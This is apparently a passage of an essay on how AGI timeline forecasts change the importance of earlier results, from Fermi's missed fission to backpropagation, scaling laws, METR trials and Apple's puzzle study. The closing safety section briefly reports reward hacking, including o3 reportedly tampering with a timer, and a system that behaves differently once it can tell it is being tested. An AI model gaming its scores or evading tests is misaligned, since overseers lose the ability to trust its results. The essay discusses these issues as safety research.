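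The uranium was in fact splitting into medium-sized nuclei. The German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out almost immediately that Fermi hadn't ruled this out, but he didn't follow it up. According to the theory of the time, an even split was 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely as the ejection of an alpha particle, which seemed to settle the question. No experiment could have persuaded someone who took those odds at face value. But the calculation rested on the wrong assumption that the neutron strikes one small part of the nucleus and leaves the rest unchanged.

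In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin showed that bombarded uranium contains barium, which is element 56. Within weeks Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch had explained how. The neutron makes the whole nucleus vibrate like a drop of liquid, and the drop can break in two. Frisch then detected the fragments directly. Physicists could now go back over nearly five years of strange observations:

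| Observation | How people explained it then | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity in Fermi's uranium, 1934 | An element heavier than uranium | Technetium, element 43, from split uranium |
| Large pulses in several groups' detectors | Bad electronics | Fragments of split nuclei |
| Strassmann's evidence of barium, 1936 | A mistake, which Meitner told him to throw away | Probably a product of fission |
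| A substance resembling lanthanum, Paris, 1938 | Possibly actinium, element 89 | Lanthanum, element 57 |

Fermi had come even closer to discovering fission than the table suggests. He put uranium in the same kind of detector that Frisch later used, but he was looking for alpha particles produced by the bombardment. He wrapped the sample in thin aluminium foil to block the alpha particles that uranium emits naturally, and the foil also stopped the fission fragments.

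The 1934 experiments therefore turned out to be most of the work needed to discover fission, so less work had remained than it seemed. They weren't necessarily most of the work needed to build a reactor. Hahn, in *Enrico Fermi and Uranium Fission*, recalled that physicists soon showed that fission also releases a few neutrons, which could split further nuclei. Fermi's first reactor ran in December 1942, less than four years after Hahn and Strassmann's paper, and much of that speed came from the war.

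Rereading the earlier results also lowered the standing of one of Fermi's claims. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 1938* quotes the citation, which honoured him partly "for his demonstrations of the existence of new radioactive elements". He received the prize twelve days before Hahn and Strassmann submitted the paper that undid those demonstrations. The other half of the citation, for nuclear reactions with slow neutrons, was sound. Chemists later found elements 93 and 94 in bombarded uranium, so Fermi had been right that they could form there, though he hadn't shown it.

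All of this reinterpretation rested on experimental evidence, barium in a test tube and pulses in a detector. A forecaster who reinterprets earlier AI research based on a predicted date for AGI has no evidence as solid, because AGI hasn't arrived.

### Counting a result twice

The easiest mistake is to count a result twice, first as a reason to shorten a timeline and then, through the shorter timeline, as evidence that the result was important. Suppose the forecaster who started with a 30% probability that existing methods are enough sees a result that is three times as likely if they are than if they aren't. Her probability should rise to 56%, which moves her date for AGI earlier. If she then treats the earlier date as fresh evidence of the same strength, her probability rises to 79%, although she has learned nothing new.

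To avoid this, she can work out what her date would be without that result. Suppose all her evidence moves her date from 2045 to 2032, and everything except the result would have moved it to 2034. She then has independent reasons for an eleven-year change, and can use them to reassess the result. If the date without it would have been 2044, her other evidence supports only a one-year change and gives her almost no independent reason to reassess the result.

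People make the same mistake with other people's views if they count METR's report, news stories about it such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), and each forecaster's new date as separate evidence.

### Hindsight, and history with only the winners

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome affects people's judgment of the past. In experiments he published in 1975, people read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Another group read that the Gurkhas had won and put the chance of that at 38%, compared with 21% among people who weren't told the outcome.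 When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, they still overestimated the probability of the reported outcome.

Hindsight bias is a mistake about what people should have believed at the time, so it is reasonable to let new evidence change one's view of what was true. Physicists were right to conclude in 1939 that Fermi had split uranium in 1934, but this alone didn't show that he should have known. Niels Bohr reacted to the explanation by saying "Oh, what idiots we have all been!", and Emilio Segrè, who took part in the Rome experiments, later suggested that somebody could have found fission as early as 1935. Pearson warns that almost any discovery looks late with hindsight.

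The critics have better evidence than hindsight here, because Noddack's paper is from 1934. By then physicists also knew enough about nuclear energies to see that splitting uranium would release a great deal of energy and some free neutrons. Predictions written beforehand are the best protection against hindsight bias, but AI research has few of the right kind. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its loss figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. People can now easily look at the curve and feel that each ability appeared where it should have.

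Noddack's story is also a warning about histories that keep only the winners. She and her husband had discovered the element rhenium, but they had also claimed to discover element 43, and that claim was wrong. Segrè suggested that this made Fermi's group suspicious of her. A history that mentions only her correct objection makes the group look foolish, while one that includes both claims makes their doubts easier to understand. (The substance that Fermi mistook for a new heavy element was, of all things, element 43.)

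The same selection can make an early AI result seem more predictive than it was. If only two of twenty exciting demonstrations lead anywhere, a historian who writes only about those two will find that success always followed. To judge how much an early neural-network result should have impressed people, one would have to compare it with equally impressive early results from programmes that stopped.

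### When the forecast may move back

Forecasters often revise their dates, whereas physicists haven't had to retract the discovery of fission. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date later, and in 2026 he moved it earlier. Anyone who had reassessed earlier research after each revision would have judged the same results less important and then more important again.

A forecast date that moved earlier after a one-off gain is especially likely to move later again. Todd thought one of the two most plausible explanations for why AI seemed to speed up in early 2026 was that companies had released future capabilities early, which they couldn't keep doing. He pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A forecaster who took that jump as proof that little work remained would have to change her mind once growth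 returned to normal.

She can guard against this by considering both possibilities. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that three units of work remain and that thirty do. The old result's share is then either 25% or 3%, and the average is about 14%. A common mistake is to put the average amount of work, 16.5 units, into the formula, which gives only 6%. Even the 14% is temporary, because she expects it to rise or fall a lot when she learns more.

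### What the measurements say about work and pace

If forecasters simply overestimated the remaining work, existing methods should keep improving across many kinds of task. If the pace has risen, improvement should be faster than before. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on both. Experienced American workers made over 60,000 judgments of answers from 41 language models to about 12,000 examples of tasks from the workers' own occupations. An answer succeeded if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits.

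Mertens and colleagues found that AI progress looks like a "rising tide", which lifts success on all tasks a little at a time, rather than "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters tasks it used to fail. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to just over 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Success rates were only about seven percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long.

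The study mildly supports the idea that less work remains than sceptics thought, because no kind of text-based work in it stood out as beyond the reach of current methods. The support is only mild because a success rate doesn't measure how much work remains, and the remaining failures could take two years or fifty to remove. The tasks were also self-contained, answers were limited to 700 words, and the researchers had used GPT-4 to exclude work where a language model would save little time.

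The study shows no clear rise in pace, since a steady trend fitted the whole period reasonably well. But the newest models it covers date from August 2025, so it can't confirm or refute METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025.

The study by Mertens and colleagues shows how much the apparent pace of progress depends on the measure. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% over five quarters increases the log-odds of success by about 0.35 a year. In this study, making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds by only 0.27, so a year's progress offsets a roughly twentyfold increase in length, and the task length at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. On the software and research tasks that METR used for its first time horizons, making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds by 1.08, so the same gain in success would give a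 doubling time of eleven months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to quote the success rate, which rose by eight to ten points a year. If that continues, models will succeed on 88% to 97% of tasks like those in the study by 2030, which they regard as an upper bound.

Other measurements show a faster pace, though not everywhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up at about the time that companies introduced reasoning models. The fourth, from a test called WeirdML V2, didn't speed up. That test gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that companies had been training them for. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at discoveries made public by August. People were finding software vulnerabilities much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but there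 was no dramatic change in how fast they found optimizations. AI companies may have found other optimizations that they didn't publish.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration that depends on both the speed of progress and its cause. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

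The best evidence behind the revisions of late 2026 concerns the pace of progress, and a faster pace doesn't change how much of the distance to AGI most earlier results covered. The exceptions are the results that made AI useful to researchers, which now count for more. Nobody has measured the remaining work in a comparable way, so anyone who says that an old result covered a quarter of the distance needs a separate argument about how much work was left.

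## Which earlier AI results look more important now, and which less?

A result can gain importance because later systems depend on it, or because a forecaster now thinks that little work remains before general machine intelligence. Later systems are the better evidence because they already exist, and anyone can see which earlier results their builders kept. A forecast can then raise or lower a result's importance. Here, general machine intelligence is "near" if it arrives within about ten years, mostly through methods already in use, and "far" if it is decades away because something essential is still missing.

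### Backpropagation and AlexNet

Backpropagation has gained more importance than almost any other result, though it started with very small demonstrations. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about an English and an Italian family tree, such as who Colin's aunts are. The network then got the other four right. Its inputs did not specify generation or nationality, but some of its inner units had come to represent them. Another network, with only two inner units, learned to recognise symmetrical patterns, which is impossible without an inner layer.

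The method first runs the network forwards and measures the error *E* at the output. It then works backwards, one layer at a time, to find how much each weight contributed:

∂*E*/∂*w* = (∂*E*/∂*x*) × *y*

Here *w* is the weight of a connection, *y* is the output of the unit where the connection starts, and *x* is the total input to the unit where it ends. Gradient descent uses the formula's value to adjust the weight. One backward run computes this value for every weight and takes roughly as much computation as two forward runs. In a network with a billion weights, testing them one at a time would take a billion forward runs.

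Rumelhart and colleagues warned that training with backpropagation could get stuck in a poor solution, although this rarely happened, and that the method was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, pressed the biological objection in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). That objection seems less important now. In 2023, Hinton came to suspect that backpropagation is better than whatever the brain does to learn.

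The 1986 paper on backpropagation was less essential than the method. David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants, as the paper acknowledges, so the field would probably have had backpropagation within a few years without the paper. If general machine intelligence is near, it will almost certainly have been trained with backpropagation. If it is far off because machines must first be able to learn continually from a few examples, they may need a replacement for backpropagation.

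AlexNet contributed fewer new ideas. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered it in a contest to sort photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had 60 million weights and was trained in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. Its builders wrote that faster cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results.

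LeCun's group had used the same general type of network to read cheques in the 1990s, so AlexNet mostly changed what people thought an old method could do with more computing power. Investment followed quickly, and within months Google bought the new company founded by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. A result that speeds up research can stay important even if a great deal of work remains, so AlexNet's importance depends less on when general machine intelligence arrives than the importance of most other results here does.

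### From the transformer to GPT-3

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer in 2017. Earlier translation networks usually read a text one word at a time, so a thousand words took a thousand steps in sequence. A transformer compares every word with every other word and uses the results to compute, for each word, a weighted average of information from the whole text. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the representation of "it" can come mostly from "trophy". A thousand words need a million comparisons, but a graphics chip can do them in parallel.

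"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. The transformer scored 28.4 on a standard 100-point scale when translating from English to German, over two points better than any earlier system. This was a clear success in translation but hardly looked like a step towards general intelligence, although the researchers planned to try the design on images, audio and video. It looks more important now because nearly every large language model since has been a transformer. Researchers have also built other designs that perform nearly as well, which suggests that without the transformer, progress would have slowed but not stopped.

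The dispute over scaling began in 2020. In January Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute *C* grows, in proportion to *C*^(−0.05). Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. In May OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and could learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training. It got essentially all two-digit additions right, about 80% of three-digit ones and about 9% of five-digit ones. A version with 13 billion weights got only about half of the two-digit additions right.

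Within days of GPT-3's announcement, Gwern Branwen concluded that larger models would keep gaining abilities and that most researchers were ignoring the evidence. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis replied in August that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. They tested it with a story in which someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." LeCun compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the Moon. Even "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, warned that learning to predict text might eventually reach its limits.

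Both sides could cite the same curve. Using ten times the compute for an 11% reduction in loss seems hard to justify unless such small reductions bring valuable new abilities. They did, and later models stopped making mistakes like the one about the juice. The exact law held up less well than the general idea. In 2022 DeepMind's 70-billion-weight Chinchilla beat a model four times its size, showing that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used.

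The scaling laws also sped up progress, because they gave companies a reason to spend far more on training before anyone knew what a larger model could do. They are among the most important results in the field if general machine intelligence is near. LeCun's comparison may still prove right if it is far off, since steady improvement at predicting text doesn't show how close a model is to general intelligence.

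### Rewards for answers a computer can check

OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. If four are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, each solution's weight is its score minus that average, so training makes the four correct solutions more likely, with a weight of +0.75 each, and the other twelve less likely, with a weight of −0.25 each. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to learn from. One DeepSeek model trained without any worked examples improved from 15.6% to 71% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest.

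If all sixteen solutions fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and critics asked whether it teaches anything new. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises that 2% to 60% makes the model far more useful, but it may only make an existing ability more reliable.

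In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, letting both generate the same total amount of text across their attempts. The two kinds did about equally well on an older set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 one. The widening gap may reflect a real advantage on harder problems, or models may have seen some of the older problems in training.

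The mathematical proofs of late 2026 make it harder to believe that this training adds nothing important. They don't quite settle the matter, since 10,000 agents working for 88 hours can make a very large number of attempts.

The importance of this result depends more on the timeline than that of any other here. If developers find good automatic checks for open-ended work, or if skill on checkable problems carries over to open-ended work, reinforcement learning could supply much of what general machine intelligence still lacks. Otherwise it will have produced systems that excel at mathematics and programming, and the milestones that cover all mental work could remain far off.

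### Was AlphaGo a forerunner?

AlphaGo was an earlier success for reinforcement learning, and experts disagreed about it from the start. DeepMind's program first learned from about 30 million positions in human games of Go, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

In January 2016, after AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the win was a sign of a possibly short timeline to general machine intelligence, whereas Deep Blue and robotic cars had not been. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took a narrower view in 2017. He pointed out that Go has fixed rules, no hidden information, a clear winner and a perfect simulator in which a program can play millions of games, and that picking up objects in a warehouse has almost none of these advantages.

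For several years, developments in AI supported Karpathy's view of AlphaGo. Its methods spread mainly to other games, while the first broadly capable systems came from predicting text. But mathematics turned out to share most of Go's advantages when proofs were written in the formal language Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which adapted the AlphaZero method to such proofs, contributed to a silver-medal-standard result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Training language models on problems with checkable answers also resembles AlphaGo's self-play, though these models start with far more general knowledge and usually don't search through a tree of moves.

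AlphaGo was therefore a forerunner of the results in mathematics, and people who dismissed it as a board-game trick underestimated it. But Karpathy's list still describes how proving a theorem differs from managing a hospital. AlphaGo will look much more important if developers can build good simulators or checks for ordinary work, and only moderately important if they can't.

### Sutton's lesson and the replies

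In March 2019, before GPT-3, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton offered a general explanation for why some results last. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later holds them back, and that methods that can use ever more computation eventually do better. He thought search and learning were the two kinds of method that could keep using more computation without obvious limit.

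Sutton gave four examples. A program using deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones such as edges.

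The roboticist Rodney Brooks published *A Better Lesson* (2019) six days after Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. He thought Sutton had overlooked the knowledge that people still supply, in another form, when they design the network, choose the training procedure and label the data. Networks used for photographs, for example, have a built-in assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks expected that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude.

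In 2020, Google researchers tested a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million photographs, but better when trained on 300 million. The built-in knowledge Brooks defended was an advantage only at the smaller scale, as Sutton's argument predicts. But people designed the transformer too, so the experiment doesn't show that human ingenuity is unnecessary.

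Brooks also objected that growth in computing power was running out. Some chip designers told him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. He also noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20, and he considered such power use unsustainable. Chips did become harder to improve, but companies bought enormous numbers of them, so the largest training runs kept growing. Sutton's conclusion has therefore held so far, but because of increased spending rather than the falling prices he had relied on. This growth can't continue forever, since spending can't keep multiplying once it is a large share of the economy.

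As a compromise, a reader of Brooks's post suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does this for photographs when data are scarce. But it is hard to know in advance which assumptions are safe.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" draws on cases where methods that relied on computation had already won. It gives no date and doesn't forecast that language models will reach general intelligence. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can", and in 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models were probably a dead end, because they imitate what people write and don't learn from their own experience. If he is right, methods that learn from experience will eventually replace language models, and the essay's lesson about superseded methods will apply to GPT-3 as well.

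### Hand-built knowledge and long preparation

Cyc has lost more of its importance than almost any other AI project. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic, for instance that nobody can be in two places at once. Once Cyc contained enough of these facts, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading. Drew McDermott, who had worked on the logical approach himself, argued in 1987 that little human reasoning is deduction, so a large store of logical facts wouldn't produce intelligence. By the 2020s Cyc contained tens of millions of statements, after about 2,000 person-years of work. Language models learned much of the same common sense from ordinary text, without hand-written facts to start from.

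Yet some hand-built knowledge has become more valuable. Mathematicians have written over a million lines of definitions and proofs for Mathlib, a shared library for the proof checker Lean. AI systems can build on Mathlib, and Lean can check the proofs they write. Mathlib works partly because mathematics has exact definitions, while common sense is full of exceptions. If general machine intelligence is far off because language models remain unreliable, something like Cyc could still be useful for checking their reasoning, as Lenat proposed in a 2023 paper with Marcus.

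It is still unclear how important cognitive architectures will prove to be. These are designs for a whole mind, such as Soar and ACT-R, which researchers began to develop in the 1970s and 1980s. They typically have a working memory for the current situation, separate long-term memories, and rules that choose the next action. Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, hoped that a single architecture could explain all of human thought. None of these designs led to general ability, because people had to supply most of the knowledge by hand.

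Developers of AI agents have returned to a layout similar to that of cognitive architectures such as ACT-R, with a language model in place of the rules and with notes and files as memory. GPT-6 Astra scored far better on ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its reasoning between moves, so the parts around the model matter. It is less clear that the older research helped anyone design them. If continual learning turns out to need a carefully organised memory, cognitive architectures will look more important. ACT-R's value as a theory of how people think doesn't depend on when general machine intelligence arrives.

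Simulating a scanned brain is a clearer example of work that needs decades. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Brain simulation will probably arrive too late to be a route to general machine intelligence unless that is still far off. In that case simulation becomes a useful alternative, because it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence first.

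### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

A negative result can still matter after its main conclusion stops holding. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, while economics experts predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

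Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, where people knew their code extremely well and projects had very high standards. They warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help.

METR began a second study in August 2025, and METR (2026) published these comparisons the following February:

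| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 people | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, 10 people from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, 47 new people | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, but the true improvement was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people less willing to take part. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is not a good estimate of the effect of AI in late 2026.

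The trial's other finding, that programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed, has become more important. After finishing, they still believed AI had cut their working time by 20%. If a task would have taken an hour without AI, it took about 71 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 48. Recent dates for the Automated Coder depend partly on what staff at AI companies say about their own productivity, so it matters a great deal how far people can misjudge it.

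In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some unimportant work much faster. A researcher may build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but she wouldn't have spent a week on it. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

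Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Anthropic's coding tool. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, which gave time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures apply only to tasks people chose to do with the tool. If such tasks took up half of someone's working time before AI, a 13-fold saving on them would make the whole job only about 1.9 times as fast.

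### Apple's puzzles

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* drew more attention for its puzzles than for its mathematics tests. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy dropped to nearly zero as more were added. Among the hardest puzzles, the models wrote less reasoning as difficulty increased, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills for planning.

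Critics soon found problems with the tests. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models, with very high accuracy, wrote a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The written-out solution has 32,767 moves, and the models in Apple's experiments could write about 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text), fewer than two per move. But this limit can't explain failures at around eight disks, where the solution has only 255 moves.

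Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a better explanation. They suppose that the comparisons between words inside a transformer are always slightly wrong. These small errors add up over a long, repetitive task until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong symbol. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, *r* for the noise and *q* for the number of ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

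accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. Suppose *r* is 1/10,000 and *c* is the number of moves. Accuracy is then 92% for six disks, 14% for eight and 1% for ten. A graph of this looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, though the noise never changes. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks and three models. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one, so it probably isn't the whole story.

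If the trouble is accumulated error, checking each step should fix it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to a language model and asked repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

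1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that is right 99% of the time has essentially no chance of finishing without a mistake if it answers once per move. If it answers repeatedly until one move leads by three votes, it has about a 34% chance, and with a lead of four, about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

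Apple's results still show that a long answer from a single model can fail abruptly, and that success on short problems doesn't reliably predict success on long ones. They no longer support the conclusion that language models can't carry out long chains of reasoning. The remedy is also limited, because it relied on people having already divided the puzzle into identical small steps. If general machine intelligence is still far off, a more likely reason is that nobody can divide up or check work such as choosing a research programme.

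### Safety research on present and future systems

A shorter timeline also changes which safety research seems most useful. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that researchers should focus on what he called prosaic AGI, general intelligence built with known methods and no fundamentally new ideas about how minds work. He gave it a better than 10% chance and thought that, if it was possible at all, it might well come between 2026 and 2036.

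Christiano argued that safety work on prosaic AGI was worthwhile even if prosaic AGI wasn't the most likely outcome, because researchers could already experiment on this kind of system and he guessed that an hour of safety work was about ten times as valuable if AI arrived within fifteen years. He also considered the objection that nobody yet knew the details of the final design. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one, and work on it is useless for any other, then waiting until the design is clear makes each hour of work at most four times as valuable, but researchers may have very little time left by then.

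*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) set out five practical problems that researchers could study in existing systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The problem became much more pressing once companies trained language models on automatic scores. In 2025 METR caught o3 tampering with the timer that measured how fast its programs ran.

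To illustrate with invented numbers how the timeline affects such work, suppose a finding about present models has a 50% chance of being useful if general machine intelligence is near, but only 5% if it is far, because the systems will have changed. Suppose also that a theoretical programme that needs twenty years has a 5% chance of being useful if general machine intelligence is near and 40% if it is far.

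| | 20% chance that it is near | 60% chance that it is near |
|---|---|---|
| Finding about present models | 14% | 32% |
| Slow theoretical programme | 33% | 19% |

The order reverses, although neither piece of research has changed. But if the theory would do three times as much good when it works, the theoretical programme comes out ahead again, at 57 to 32. The main dispute is whether theory deserves that extra weight.

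Taylor and colleagues (2016), at MIRI, accepted that future AI might resemble the machine learning of the time, but they wanted solutions that would also work for much more capable systems. They considered a method unsatisfactory if it depended on the system not discovering some fact or not thinking of some strategy. For example, a test that works only because the AI can't tell it is being tested may fail on a more capable AI, when people need the test most. Some at MIRI also doubted that anyone could make prosaic AGI (AGI built with existing techniques) safe without understanding intelligence much better. If they are right, a short timeline makes theoretical research more urgent but less likely to be ready in time.

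Christiano replied in 2016 that impossibility is hard to prove, but that a convincing proof would be valuable because it would show that safety depends on people agreeing to hold back. Experiments can also contribute to that case by showing which methods stop working as models become more capable.

AI could also greatly speed up a theoretical programme that would take people twenty years, if it can prove the theorems, and the proofs of 2026 make this plausible. But much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right definitions, such as what it means for an AI to be honest or to accept correction, and a proof checker cannot test whether a definition captures what people care about. Theory that already has precise questions should therefore lose less value from a short timeline than theory that does not yet have them. A long pause in AI development would help both, because they depend on how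 many years remain.
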